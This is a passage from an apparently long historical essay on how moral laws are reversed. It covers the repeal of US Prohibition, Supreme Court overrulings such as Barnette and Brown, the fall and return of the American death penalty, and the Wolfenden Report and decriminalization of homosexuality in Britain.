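The Democratic platform of 1932 called for outright repeal. The Republicans, who were more divided, proposed a new amendment that would let states choose but keep some federal control over liquor. The WONPR endorsed the Democratic candidate, Franklin Roosevelt, even though Sabin and many other members were Republicans. The AAPA refused to endorse anyone for president. Its leaders mostly preferred the Democrats, but repeal needed two thirds of Congress and would probably need Republican votes. The AAPA instead spent more than $300,000 on congressional races, almost a quarter of what the Democratic national committee spent, and supported wet candidates from both parties.

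Roosevelt won 42 of the 48 states, mainly because of the Depression, but politicians of both parties also took the result as a mandate to end Prohibition. The outgoing House, which had three months left in its term, voted on repeal on December 5, 1932. The motion got 272 votes to 144, six short of the required two thirds. Nine months earlier, a milder resolution had won 187 votes from nearly the same members.

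In January 1933 a Senate committee proposed a weaker amendment that would have let Congress ban saloons and sent the question to state legislatures. The AAPA and WONPR rejected it. Shouse said he would rather keep the Eighteenth Amendment than accept a repeal that left the federal government in charge. This was risky because the session was running out and most state legislatures would soon adjourn for a year or more. In February the Democratic leader in the Senate backed their position. The Senate chose ratification by conventions, removed the clause on saloons by 33 votes to 32, and passed the amendment by 63 to 23. The House passed it four days later by 289 to 121.

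### Why the repealers wanted conventions

Congress had never sent an amendment to state conventions for ratification. The idea had spread after a federal judge ruled in 1930 that the Eighteenth Amendment was invalid because legislatures had ratified it. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the ruling a year later, so opponents of Prohibition could not use the courts to avoid the amendment process. But the publicity helped persuade both parties to promise in 1932 that state conventions would vote on repeal. Opponents of Prohibition expected to do better with voters than with legislatures, where rural districts had extra seats and many members had voted for Prohibition for years.

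No state had a law for holding a ratifying convention. Lawyers disagreed about whether Congress or the states should set the rules, and many people expected a long delay while the courts decided. The Voluntary Committee of Lawyers had anticipated the problem. Its chairman, Joseph Choate, and a Columbia University law professor drafted a model bill for the states and finished it a few days before Congress acted. In states where the deadline for new bills was close, supporters had already introduced bills with only a title, and they added the text when it arrived.

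The model bill made the conventions as much like a referendum as possible. Each state would hold a statewide vote between a list of delegates pledged to repeal and a list pledged against it, so that its legislature could not draw districts to favor the drys. Thirty-nine states had made arrangements for conventions within four months. Arizona made it a crime for delegates to break their pledges. The conventions were a formality, and New Hampshire's took 17 minutes.

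By November 1933, 37 states had voted. Kyvig counts nearly 21 million voters, of whom 72.9 percent favored repeal. Only North and South Carolina voted against it. Utah became the thirty-sixth state to ratify on December 5, 288 days after Congress sent the amendment to the states.

The vote was so lopsided that the convention route may not have been necessary. Ley and Clayton point out that even under this route, a hostile legislature could have obstructed repeal by refusing to hold a convention or rigging the choice of delegates. They think conventions appealed to politicians mainly because legislators could leave the decision to "the people" and avoid a vote that would anger half their supporters.

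But conventions may also have decided whether repeal succeeded. The legislatures of Georgia, Kansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and North Dakota never passed a convention law. The Carolinas voted dry. In Tennessee and Utah, the areas outside the main cities had dry majorities and probably had more than their share of legislative seats. Nebraska, Oklahoma and South Dakota dropped their elections once the result was certain, so nobody knows how they would have voted. If the legislatures of all 12 states had voted no, repeal would have passed with exactly the 36 states it needed, and one more refusal would have stopped it.

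### What changed people's minds

Public opinion about Prohibition reversed in 14 years, which is very fast for a moral question. In *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict*, Camilo García-Jimeno (2016) argues that people learned from what they saw. In his model, each resident of a city has a moral view of drinking, which hardly changes, and a separate belief about whether Prohibition causes crime, which changes with experience. Residents decide together how strictly to enforce the ban. Strict enforcement leads to more violence, so they revise their beliefs and relax enforcement, and the alcohol market recovers.

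García-Jimeno fitted the model to data on policing, crime and alcohol laws in American cities. He attributes a 15 percent increase in the homicide rate to enforcing Prohibition. As cities learned and relaxed enforcement, the alcohol market grew back to 60 percent of its earlier size.

Oddly, the model implies that a badly mistaken law may be easier to get rid of if people enforce it seriously from the start. In an earlier version from 2011, García-Jimeno found that people had started out very optimistic about the ban, whatever their moral views. He then simulated what would have happened if they had been more doubtful. They would have enforced the ban less and suffered less crime, but they would also have learned more slowly and taken longer to turn against it.

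Individual cases fit the model well. Sabin still thought drunkenness was unacceptable, but she concluded that the ban was producing more of it. John D. Rockefeller Jr., whose family's money had helped the Anti-Saloon League, said much the same when he announced his support for repeal. Both kept their moral views but changed their beliefs about what the law did.

The timing also fits an explanation based on learning, since about 63 percent of Massachusetts voters asked their legislators to seek repeal in November 1928, almost a year before the stock market crash. But learning alone does not explain repeal, because drug prohibition is still in force after the public has had decades to observe its harms.

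### The lost taxes

Donald Boudreaux and A. C. Pritchard think Congress cared more about money. In *The Price of Prohibition* (1994), they note that liquor taxes had provided about a third of federal revenue in the decades before the First World War. Congress could hardly afford to ban alcohol until it had another source of income. The income tax became that source, raising $125 million in 1916 and $2.3 billion in 1918. Congress passed the tax law behind most of that increase in October 1917, two months before it gave final approval to the Prohibition amendment.

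During the Depression, income tax receipts fell by 60 percent between 1930 and 1933, after adjusting for prices. Taxes on legal alcohol offered a way to replace that revenue, and they rose from 2 percent of federal revenue in 1933 to 13 percent in 1936. A leader of the repeal campaign in the House said in 1934 that without the revenue argument, repeal would have taken at least ten more years.

Boudreaux and Pritchard also ask why Congress did not stop paying for enforcement, as legislatures often do with unpopular moral laws. When Boudreaux and Pritchard wrote, several states still had unenforced adultery laws, which nobody had bothered to repeal because nobody would gain much by it. Leaving Prohibition unenforced would have let people drink, but Congress could not openly tax a product that the Constitution banned, so it had to repeal the amendment to get the revenue.

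The revenue explanation accounts well for why Congress chose formal repeal, but less well for the whole reversal. In 1914, when the income tax raised only a seventh as much as customs duties and liquor taxes combined, a majority of the House already voted for a prohibition amendment, though not the two thirds it needed. And the votes in Massachusetts and Wisconsin came before the Depression, when the Treasury had plenty of money. Boudreaux and Pritchard accept that public opinion helped but consider it less important than revenue. They have only one repeal to study, and falling revenue, rising unemployment and a change of government all came at about the same time, so their evidence cannot really settle which mattered more.

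### Parties and timing

Ley and Clayton put more weight on the political parties. The Eighteenth Amendment had passed without either party's support, so neither had much reason to defend it when it became unpopular. By 1932 the Democrats were building a coalition of southern whites and northern city dwellers, many of them Catholic or Jewish immigrants who saw the ban as an attack on their customs. Promising to let each state decide suited both groups, because beer could be legal again in northern cities without forcing southern states to give up their own bans.

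The House votes of 1932 are the best evidence that politics determined the timing of repeal. Support for changing Prohibition rose by 85 votes between March and December, though the House's membership barely changed. Federal revenue had already collapsed by March, and members had known about the crime under Prohibition for years. The election result was the main new information they had by December. This fits Ragusa's finding that Congress is most likely to repeal laws just after a party returns from a long time out of power.

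But party control alone would not have been enough under Article V. Majorities of Republicans in both houses also voted for repeal, as did majorities of voters in nearly every state that held an election. The evidence fits a sequence in which experience turned much of the public against Prohibition during the 1920s, the Depression gave politicians a reason to act, and the election convinced them that it was safe to do so. Without that earlier shift in opinion, the government elected in 1932 would probably have legalized beer but left the Eighteenth Amendment in place.

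### What the dry states kept

The Twenty-first Amendment ended national Prohibition but protected states that wanted to stay dry. Its second section bans bringing liquor into a state in violation of that state's laws. Since the nineteenth century, dry states had been able to close their own saloons but had struggled to stop shipments from their neighbors. In 1913 Congress had given them the power to block these shipments, but some senators feared that the Supreme Court might one day strike that law down. The amendment put the protection in the Constitution, which made it more secure than it had been before Prohibition.

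Letting each state choose made repeal easier to accept. Someone who thought drinking was wrong could vote for the amendment and still campaign for a ban in their own state. Prohibitionists could no longer impose a ban on New York, but they could keep one in Mississippi if their neighbors agreed. Not every moral commitment allows a similar compromise. Few opponents of slavery, for example, would have been satisfied with leaving the decision to each state.

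Few states used their power to ban alcohol for long. Davis finds that only three kept most of their prohibition laws after repeal, although 26 had some form of prohibition in April 1917. Most of the others set up licensing systems or state-run liquor stores, which raised money and let the states keep some control over drinking. By 2008 no state banned alcohol.

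## Courts that overrule themselves, and the return of the death penalty

Repealing Prohibition took two thirds of Congress and 36 states. The US Supreme Court needs only five of its nine votes to overrule one of its own earlier decisions and change what the Constitution means in practice. Some of the best-known moral corrections in American history came about this way. But five later justices can overturn the new ruling just as easily, and legislatures can sometimes get around it, as they did after the Court struck down the death penalty in 1972.

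### Why courts follow precedent

A precedent is an earlier decision that guides later cases on the same question. Lower courts have to follow the precedents of higher ones. A supreme court has no court above it, so its judges decide for themselves how closely to follow their predecessors. *Stare decisis*, Latin for "to stand by things decided", is the principle that they normally should. In a 2018 report, the Congressional Research Service, which does research for Congress, gives the usual reasons for it. People can plan around a stable rule, and lawyers don't have to argue every question from the beginning. Judges who keep decisions they dislike also show that the law is more than the opinions of whoever sits on the court.

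The justices follow precedent less strictly when interpreting the Constitution than when interpreting ordinary statutes. Congress can rewrite a statute they have misread, but overriding their misreading of the Constitution requires an amendment, and amendments have overturned only five of the Court's decisions. Justice Louis Brandeis made this argument in 1932, in a passage quoted in the National Constitution Center's *A short list of overturned Supreme Court landmark decisions*. He thought a settled answer mattered more than a right one on most questions, but not on constitutional ones, because legislators could hardly ever repair a mistake.

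Even so, a majority is supposed to have some reason for overruling a decision beyond thinking it wrong. The Congressional Research Service lists five factors the justices have considered: the quality of the decision's reasoning, whether lower courts can apply its rule consistently, whether it conflicts with related decisions, whether the understanding of the facts has changed, and whether overruling it would harm people who have planned around it. The majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) named all of these except changed facts. The lists are of little use for predicting when the Court will overrule a decision, because the justices have never said how to weigh the factors or whether there are others.

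British judges were stricter for a long time. In 1898 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that its own decisions bound it, so only Parliament could correct them. In July 1966 the Lord Chancellor announced that the Lords would depart from an earlier decision when it seemed right, while taking care not to upset contracts, property arrangements or the criminal law. The Lords used the power sparingly. In 1986 they overruled a decision on attempted crimes that was only a year old, and Lord Bridge, who had voted for the earlier decision, wrote the main opinion.

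### How often it happens

Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?* uses the Library of Congress's official list of overruled decisions. It finds that 236 of the U.S. Supreme Court's 29,202 rulings up to the term that began in 2024, or 0.8 percent, overturned at least one earlier decision. The rate was highest between 1965 and 1984, at 2.1 percent, and has been 1.4 percent since 2005. The overturned decisions had stood for about 29 years on average, and ten of them for a century or more. The count predates two well-known overrulings in June 2026.

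These figures leave out decisions that the Court largely nullifies without formally overruling. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the majority said it was only updating a 1986 precedent on racial gerrymandering. Wake Up To Politics' *How Often Does the Supreme Court Overturn Precedent?* (2026) quotes Justice Elena Kagan's reply that the majority had transformed the precedent "under the guise" of updating it. Other precedents fall out of use without being expressly overruled, such as *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 decision that allowed forced sterilization. The count also does not measure how many of the remaining decisions are mistakes, so a low rate could mean that the justices are usually right or that they rarely admit to being wrong.

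### The flag salute

The fastest well-known case of a court correcting itself took three years. In 1935 a school district in Minersville, Pennsylvania, expelled Lillian and William Gobitas, aged 12 and 10, for refusing to salute the flag. They were Jehovah's Witnesses, who regard the salute as worship of an image. In *Minersville School District v. Gobitis* (a clerk had misspelled the name), the Supreme Court upheld the expulsions in June 1940 by eight votes to one. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that national unity was a legitimate aim and that judges should not second-guess school boards about how to promote it. He said that anyone who disagreed could try to persuade the legislature.

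France was collapsing that month, and many Americans took the decision as confirmation that Witnesses were disloyal. Mobs beat them and burned a meeting hall in Maine. The American Civil Liberties Union counted nearly 1,500 victims in 335 communities during 1940. Schools expelled more children, and West Virginia made the salute compulsory statewide, borrowing some of Frankfurter's language.

Hugo Black, William Douglas and Frank Murphy had voted with Frankfurter, but in June 1942 they dissented in a different case about Jehovah's Witnesses and said they now thought *Gobitis* was wrong too. Harlan Stone had dissented in 1940, so four justices now opposed the decision. Lower courts are supposed to follow Supreme Court precedent, but a federal court in West Virginia then declined to follow *Gobitis*, on the grounds that most of the justices who had taken part in the decision and were still on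 the Court no longer believed in it.

Two new justices, Robert Jackson and Wiley Rutledge, supplied the rest of the majority. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette*, the Court overruled *Gobitis* by six votes to three on Flag Day, June 14, 1943. Jackson answered Frankfurter directly, writing that a bill of rights was meant to put some questions beyond the reach of majorities. Telling a tiny and unpopular sect to win over the legislature, he argued in effect, ignored that purpose.

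Neither the changes of mind nor the new appointments would have been enough alone. The violence may have persuaded the three justices who switched, much as the effects of Prohibition persuaded its former supporters, but their short statement in 1942 did not give it as a reason. The correction was also unusually easy because nobody had built a business or a school system on the compulsory salute, so the argument that people had relied on the earlier decision had no force.

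### From *Plessy* to *Brown*

Segregation was much harder to undo. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Court voted seven to one to uphold a Louisiana law requiring separate railway carriages for Black and white passengers. Southern states then built separate schools, hospitals and parks on the principle that separation was lawful if the facilities were equal, though they almost never were.

The lawyers of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), led by Charles Hamilton Houston and later Thurgood Marshall, began with graduate and law schools, where they could win without asking the Court to overrule *Plessy*. Few southern states had any such schools for Black students, so most could not claim to offer equal ones. In 1938 the Court held that Missouri could not meet its duty by paying a Black applicant to study law in another state. Texas opened a new law school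 for Black students, but in *Sweatt v. Painter* (1950) the justices unanimously found it unequal, partly because it lacked the reputation and influential graduates of the University of Texas. On the same day they ruled against Oklahoma, which had admitted a Black doctoral student but made him sit apart in the classroom, library and cafeteria.

After 1950 *Plessy* was still law, but a state could hardly satisfy it. A new school for Black students could not match the old and powerful alumni of an established one, and a school that admitted Black students could not make them sit apart. These cases let the justices present the next step as the end of a series. Each had disrupted few arrangements that relied on *Plessy*, because it affected few students.

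The Court first heard *Brown v. Board of Education*, which combined several challenges to segregated public schools, in December 1952. The justices were split. Douglas later recorded that only four had been ready to rule against segregation, though Frankfurter remembered a narrow majority for doing so. They ordered the case reargued. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, who had been reluctant to overrule *Plessy*, died in September 1953, and President Eisenhower replaced him with Earl Warren, the governor of California. Warren spent months persuading the other justices, and on May 17, 1954, the Court ruled unanimously that segregated schools were unconstitutional.

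Warren's opinion in *Brown v. Board of Education* relied partly on changed facts. The *Plessy* majority had claimed that if Black people felt segregation as a mark of inferiority, they were choosing to see it that way. Warren cited psychological research on the harm to children and rejected anything in *Plessy* that contradicted it. His opinion dealt only with education, but the Court extended the ruling to buses and other facilities over the next few years.

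Schools changed far more slowly than the law. In the 1963–64 school year, only about 1 percent of Black children in the former Confederate states attended school with white children. The share rose quickly after Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which let the federal government cut off money to segregated schools. The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg concluded in *The Hollow Hope* (1991) that courts achieve little social change without help from elected officials. His conclusion may undervalue what *Brown* did for the civil rights movement, but the school figures are hard to explain otherwise.

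### *Dobbs* and the direction of overruling

Justices who overrule a precedent nearly always compare themselves to the Court that decided *Brown*. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), five justices overruled *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that recognized a constitutional right to abortion. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that *Roe* was, like *Plessy*, badly wrong from the start. In his view, nothing in the Constitution's text or the country's history supported the right, and the Court had taken a moral question away from voters. He gave little weight to people's reliance on *Roe*, because he thought reliance mattered mainly when people had made definite property or contract arrangements.

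The three dissenters rejected the comparison with *Brown*, arguing that *Brown* had followed real changes in facts and law, while nothing relevant to *Roe* had changed except who sat on the Court. Women had planned their education, work and families around the right for half a century. In 1992 the Court had kept the core of *Roe* for similar reasons, although several of the justices who voted to keep it had doubts about its reasoning, according to the Congressional Research Service. *Dobbs* used the same procedure that had ended school segregation. Opponents of abortion believed it corrected a grave moral error, while supporters of abortion rights believed it took away a basic liberty.

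The Supreme Court's overrulings in 2026 were about how the government works. *Trump v. Slaughter* allowed the president to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, ending the protection that *Humphrey's Executor* had given them in 1935. Rebecca Slaughter, a commissioner the president had fired, argued that Congress had relied on the old rule when it designed many agencies. The majority replied that this reliance was the problem. A day later, in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission*, the Court struck down limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates. The Federal Election Commission's summary confirms that the ruling overturned a 2001 decision known as *Colorado II*.

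| Earlier decision | Overruled in | Years it stood | Vote | Members of the old majority who switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gobitis* (1940) | *Barnette* (1943) | 3 | 6–3 | 3 |
| *Plessy* (1896) | *Brown* (1954) | 58 | 9–0 | 0 |
| *Roe* (1973) | *Dobbs* (2022) | 49 | 5–4 | 0 |
| *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) | *Slaughter* (2026) | 91 | 6–3 | 0 |
| *Colorado II* (2001) | *NRSC* (2026) | 25 | 6–3 | 0 |

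The flag-salute case is the only one of the five in which judges corrected themselves. In the other four, every member of the original majority had left the Court by the time it overruled the decision. *Lawrence v. Texas*, which in 2003 overruled a 1986 decision upholding sodomy laws, also depended on new appointments. Justices therefore resemble legislators, who mostly repeal laws after power changes hands, but justices serve for life, so the change can take decades.

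Critics and defenders of the present Court disagree about whether it overrules precedents too readily. Wake Up To Politics reports that the Court has overruled 1.6 precedents per term under Chief Justice John Roberts, compared with 3.1 under Warren and 3.4 under Warren Burger. Morrison (2026), in *John Roberts*, objects to how broad the changes are, counting at least ten major areas in which the Roberts Court has overturned the law. Both can be right, since a court can overrule few precedents but choose important ones.

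### *Furman* and the return of executions

By the late 1960s the American death penalty seemed to be dying out. Executions had fallen from nearly 200 a year in the 1930s to two in 1967, then stopped while NAACP lawyers challenged the penalty in court. On June 29, 1972, the Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Furman v. Georgia* that the death sentences before it were cruel and unusual punishment. The reasoning applied to nearly every death penalty law in the country, and around 600 prisoners escaped execution.

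The five justices in the majority disagreed about why, and each wrote his own opinion, as did all four dissenters. William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall, by then a justice, thought the death penalty was always unconstitutional. Douglas objected that judges and juries used it mainly against poor people and minorities. Potter Stewart compared a death sentence to being struck by lightning, because juries had no rules for choosing which few of the many people guilty of similar crimes would die. Byron White thought states used it too rarely to deter anyone. Only Brennan and Marshall had rejected the punishment itself, and Burger pointed out in dissent that legislatures might satisfy the other three justices in the majority by writing better laws.

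Legislators responded to the ruling with new laws. Florida passed its statute in December 1972, within six months of the ruling. By mid-1976, 35 states had new death penalty laws, and Congress had passed one for aircraft hijackings that caused a death. Juries had already sentenced more than 460 people to death under the new laws. To keep juries from misusing their discretion, some laws made death mandatory for certain crimes, while others let juries decide but gave them instructions.

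The Court ruled on five of these statutes on July 2, 1976. In *Gregg v. Georgia* it upheld Georgia's by seven votes to two. Under the new law, a jury first decided guilt and then heard separate evidence about the sentence. To impose death, jurors had to find at least one aggravating circumstance from a list of ten, such as killing for money. The state supreme court then reviewed every death sentence and compared it with those in similar cases. The Court also upheld laws from Florida and Texas, but it struck down the North Carolina and Louisiana laws that made death sentences mandatory, because juries had to be able to consider the individual defendant. Utah carried out the first execution under the new system in January 1977.

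### Backlash or invitation

Many scholars treat *Furman* as a clear case of backlash, in which a court moves ahead of public opinion and provokes a reaction that leaves its cause worse off. The legal historian Michael Klarman argued similarly that *Brown* had strengthened the most extreme segregationists in southern politics before it helped bring about civil rights laws. Gallup's polls seem to fit the backlash account of *Furman*, with the share of Americans in favor of the death penalty rising from 50 percent in March 1972 to 57 percent that November and 66 percent in 1976.

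But support for the death penalty had been growing since its record low of 42 percent in 1966, and the murder rate roughly doubled between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s. Frightened voters would probably have demanded harsher punishments even without the ruling. The best evidence that the ruling itself raised support is the seven-point jump in eight months, but a presidential campaign about law and order took place during those months.

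Another explanation is that *Furman* left supporters of the death penalty an obvious way to restore it. About 40 states had death penalty laws in 1972, and most of their legislators had never wanted to give them up. Stewart and White had objected to how states chose whom to execute, so the states changed how they chose. In 1976 both men voted to uphold Georgia's new law without contradicting their 1972 opinions, while Brennan and Marshall dissented.

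The two explanations are partly compatible. The lead opinion in *Gregg* cited the 35 new statutes as evidence that American society still accepted the punishment, so the legislative reaction became part of the legal argument. Still, of the two, only the procedural opening seems to me necessary to explain the death penalty's return.

If five justices had taken Brennan and Marshall's position, no new death penalty statute could have satisfied the Court. Supporters would have needed a constitutional amendment, which 38 states must ratify, or a change in the Court's membership.

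Three of the seven justices who upheld Georgia's law later regretted it. Lewis Powell told his biographer in 1991 that he had come to think capital punishment should be abolished, and Harry Blackmun announced in 1994 that he would no longer vote for any death sentence. John Paul Stevens concluded in 2008 that the penalty was unconstitutional, but in the same opinion he voted to allow Kentucky's lethal injections, because he felt bound by precedent.

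### Abolition in Britain and France

Parliament suspended hanging for murder in Great Britain in 1965, and the French parliament abolished the guillotine in 1981. Polls in both countries showed clear majorities for keeping the death penalty, but neither country has brought it back.

The British law abolished hanging for a trial period, which would end at the end of July 1970 unless both houses voted to make abolition permanent. They did so in December 1969, by 343 votes to 185 in the Commons. Supporters of hanging forced many more votes. Their best chance came in 1983, after Margaret Thatcher, who wanted to bring back hanging, led the Conservatives to a landslide, but the Commons rejected restoration by 368 to 223. Support for the death penalty did not fall below half in the British Social Attitudes survey until 2014, almost fifty years after the last hanging.

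In France, François Mitterrand said during the 1981 presidential campaign that he opposed the death penalty, although he knew most voters disagreed. He won, and his justice minister, Robert Badinter, took an abolition bill through the National Assembly that September by 363 votes to 117. French opinion later moved toward abolition and then partly back, and in a 2020 Ipsos poll 55 percent favored restoring the penalty.

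In Britain and France, legislators abolished the death penalty because they opposed it on principle, and only the legislature could restore it. In the United States, the Court overruled state legislators who had not changed their minds. Andrew Hammel, in *Ending the Death Penalty* (2010), also stresses that European politicians and officials were better protected from public opinion than their American counterparts, many of whom run for election as prosecutors or judges. But Britain and France also had far fewer murders than the United States, which must have made it easier for their politicians to resist demands for executions.

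Treaties came later and made abolition harder to undo. Protocol 6 to the European Convention on Human Rights, from 1983, bans the death penalty in peacetime, and Protocol 13, from 2002, bans it in wartime too. France ratified the first in 1986 and Britain only in 1999, so treaties cannot explain why British abolition survived its first three decades. A government can leave the Convention with six months' notice, but it would give up much more than a ban on executions. A United Nations protocol against the death penalty has no exit clause. France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2005 that the country could not ratify it without changing the constitution, because ratification would permanently limit national sovereignty. In 2007 France put abolition into the constitution and then ratified the protocol.

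Abolition outside the courts can also fail, as it did in the Philippines. The 1987 constitution abolished the death penalty but let Congress restore it for heinous crimes, which Congress did in 1993. Congress abolished it again in 2006, and the country joined the UN protocol against the death penalty the next year. When the lower house voted to bring executions back in 2017, opponents argued that the treaty forbade it, and the Senate did not pass the bill. The treaty was one of several obstacles, and the first abolition had no similar protection. In Europe, legal entrenchment now protects abolition even from a majority that might want executions back.

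### Executions rise as support falls

American executions are increasing again. There were 25 in 2024 (NHPR, 2025) and 47 in 2025, the most since 2009 (Davis Vanguard, *Surge in Death Penalty Cases Results in 47 Executions Across 11 States*, 2026). *Map of States With Most Executions* (Miller and Mesa, 2026) gives a total of 153 from the start of 2022 to November 20, 2026. Subtracting the 114 from 2022 through 2025 leaves 39 for 2026 so far. Florida carried out 20 of those, a state record.

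Public support is moving the other way. In October 2026 Gallup found 49 percent of adults in favor of the death penalty for murder and 45 percent against. Support had not been under half since 1971 (Jones 2026, *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level*). It peaked at 80 percent in 1994. The drop from 52 percent a year earlier is within the margin of error, and the poll's timing may have affected it. Interviews began the day after Tennessee tried and failed to execute Christa Pike, who survived two doses of the lethal drug (Miller 2026, *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution*). More people still favor the penalty than oppose it, so the poll does not show majority regret.

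Juries have also become less willing to impose death. Michigan Public (2025) reports 22 new death sentences in 2025 by mid-December, compared with 139 in 2005. Executions can still rise because most of the prisoners now being executed committed their crimes decades ago, and the pace depends on when officials choose to carry out old sentences. Robin Maher of the Death Penalty Information Center told NHPR that the 2025 increase came entirely from Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, who had scheduled a record number. The Supreme Court refused every request to delay an execution that year.

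Officials can use the same discretion to stop executions. In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom of California, which has the largest death row in the country, announced that he would commute more than 500 death sentences to life in prison. He needs the state supreme court's approval for 382 of them, because those prisoners have more than one felony conviction. The commutations would leave California's death penalty law in force, so prosecutors could still seek new death sentences.

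## Decriminalizing homosexuality by commission, parliament and court

The British Parliament legalized private sex between two men aged 21 or over in England and Wales in July 1967, less than two years after it suspended hanging. A government committee had recommended the change a decade earlier. Sex between men had been a crime there since 1533, apart from ten years in the sixteenth century. In the United States, reform went state by state until the Supreme Court struck down the remaining bans in 2003. Both reversals have lasted so far, but courts elsewhere have undone similar ones, and several governments have recently passed new bans.

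### The Wolfenden Committee

By 1954 more than a thousand men a year were going to prison for homosexual acts, according to UK Parliament's *Wolfenden Report*. Newspapers heavily covered a few prominent defendants, including Lord Montagu of Beaulieu and the journalist Peter Wildeblood. Legal scholar Caroline Derry's *The Wolfenden Report, homosexuality and women* describes a ruling class that mainly wanted such cases out of the press. Winston Churchill favored censoring press reports, while others preferred to stop some prosecutions. The Home Secretary, David Maxwell Fyfe, reluctantly gave the question to a committee on prostitution chaired by John Wolfenden, a university vice-chancellor.

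The committee met 62 times, in private. Its witnesses included judges, police officers and clergy, but History Hit's *The Wolfenden Report* also names three gay men who testified: Carl Winter, Patrick Trevor-Roper and Wildeblood, who had already been to prison. Advisers to the Catholic Church and spokesmen for the Church of England weakened the religious case for the ban by telling the committee that the law should not punish private sexual sins between adults.

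*Homosexuality and the Law* (Lafitte, 1958) summarizes the committee's figures. In the three years to March 1956, courts in England and Wales convicted 480 men of private, consensual acts with other adults. Of these men, 449 had signed written admissions, because the police usually had no other corroboration. Scottish courts, which had stricter rules on confessions, convicted nine. Nearly half of the blackmail cases reported to the police involved homosexual acts, and a victim who complained might be prosecuted along with the blackmailer. The committee thought the law probably had little effect on the amount of sex between men.

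The Wolfenden Report, published in September 1957, proposed legalizing private homosexual acts between men over 21. The committee argued that the criminal law should preserve public order and protect vulnerable people, but that there must remain an area of private morality that was "not the law's business". It added that this did not mean condoning immorality, so a member of Parliament could support the change and still tell voters that homosexuality was wrong.

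### Hart and Devlin

The judge Patrick Devlin (1959), in *The Enforcement of Morals*, attacked the committee's principle. He pointed out that English law does not let a killer plead that the victim asked to die. He argued that consent would be a defense if the criminal law existed only to protect individuals, so the law must also protect society's moral principles. In his view, a society that loses its shared morals will disintegrate, so it may defend them for the same reason that it may punish treason. He concluded that nobody can define in advance a private area that the law may never enter.

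Devlin judged a society's morality by what an imagined jury of twelve ordinary people would all agree on after discussion. He wanted lawmakers to allow as much freedom as society could safely bear, and did not think a majority's dislike was enough to justify a ban. But if people calmly judged homosexuality so abominable that its mere presence was an offense, he did not see how anyone could deny society the right to eradicate it.

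H. L. A. Hart, the professor of jurisprudence at Oxford, replied in a radio talk that year and in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963). He accepted that every society needs some shared rules, such as those against violence and fraud, but argued that Devlin had given no evidence that a society also needs to keep its existing rules about sex. Devlin could avoid needing evidence by defining a society by its current morality, but then any change in morals would count as the society's destruction. Hart explained the law on consent differently, as an attempt to protect people from harming themselves. He also warned that widespread disgust can rest on ignorance, as it did when people burned witches.

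The evidence supports Hart on disintegration. France had stopped punishing sodomy in 1791, and England has not disintegrated since 1967. Devlin later said he had meant only that any breach of shared morality *could* threaten society, but that argument would justify a law against almost anything. The ban also did poorly by Devlin's own standard, which was whether twelve people chosen at random would agree that the practice was intolerable. In a 1957 Gallup poll, 47 percent of Britons opposed decriminalization and 38 percent supported it, so twelve such people would hardly ever have agreed. Devlin seems to have accepted this, since in 1965 he signed a letter to *The Times* supporting the reform.

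He was more convincing about why moral laws last. Tolerance changes from one generation to the next, he observed, but repealing a law suggests that society now judges the conduct less severely. He thought this was one of the main obstacles to changing the law on homosexuality. The committee's distinction between crime and sin gave politicians a way to support repeal without implying that they judged the conduct less severely.

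### Ten years of delay

The Wolfenden report offered politicians some political protection if they decriminalized homosexuality, but few used it at first. In December 1957 Maxwell Fyfe, by then Lord Chancellor, told the House of Lords that the government would not act. In 1960 the Commons rejected a motion to implement the proposals by 213 votes to 99. Ministers had meanwhile enacted the committee's recommendations on prostitution within two years because, as Derry notes, the government had wanted these all along. An official inquiry can protect politicians who already want to change a law, but it does not create the will to change it.

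The Homosexual Law Reform Society, founded in 1958, kept the report in public view. Over 1,000 people attended the society's first public meeting, according to History Hit. In a 1965 National Opinion Polls survey, 63 percent of people thought private homosexual acts should not be a crime, although 93 percent thought gay men needed medical or psychiatric treatment. Most people therefore supported decriminalization before the law changed, which was never true of abolishing hanging.

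After Labour won the elections of 1964 and 1966, the Labour backbencher Leo Abse introduced a bill, and the Home Secretary, Roy Jenkins, made sure it got enough parliamentary time. MPs could vote as they liked, so the government never had to adopt the reform as its own policy. Abse presented the bill as a way to prevent homosexuality, asking the Commons how the country could "reduce the number of faulty males". The bill passed its final Commons vote by 99 to 14, after an all-night sitting.

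The Act was narrow. It set the age of consent at 21, compared with 16 for other couples, and Parliament did not equalize them until 2000. It excluded the armed forces and the merchant navy. Sex effectively counted as private only if nobody else was on the premises, so two men could still commit a crime at home if a friend was asleep in the next room. The Act also raised the penalties for public offenses, and History & Policy's *Wolfenden and beyond* (2007) reports that prosecutions increased in the years immediately after. In 2017 Parliament pardoned thousands of men, most of them dead, who had been convicted under the old laws.

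### Scotland and Northern Ireland

The 1967 Act did not apply in Scotland or Northern Ireland. Scottish prosecutors were already avoiding cases about private conduct between adults by the time Parliament repealed the ban there in 1980. Opposition to reform was much stronger in Northern Ireland. The Protestant politician Ian Paisley led a campaign called Save Ulster from Sodomy, which collected about 70,000 signatures, and in 1979 the British government dropped its plan for reform.

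Jeffrey Dudgeon, a shipping clerk in Belfast, had by then complained to the European Court of Human Rights. Police searching his home for drugs in 1976 had found letters and diaries and questioned him for hours about his sex life, though prosecutors brought no charges. In *Dudgeon v. United Kingdom* (1981), the Court ruled by 15 votes to 4 that the law's existence violated his right to a private life. The British government argued that most people in Northern Ireland opposed reform. The judges considered this relevant, but said that other people's shock or offense could not by itself justify criminal penalties for consenting adults. They also noted that the authorities had not recently enforced the law against private acts between men over 21, which suggested that Northern Ireland could do without it.

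Parliament changed the law in 1982. Ministers who had given in to Paisley's campaign three years earlier could now say that the country's treaty obligations required the change.

### Repeal in the American states

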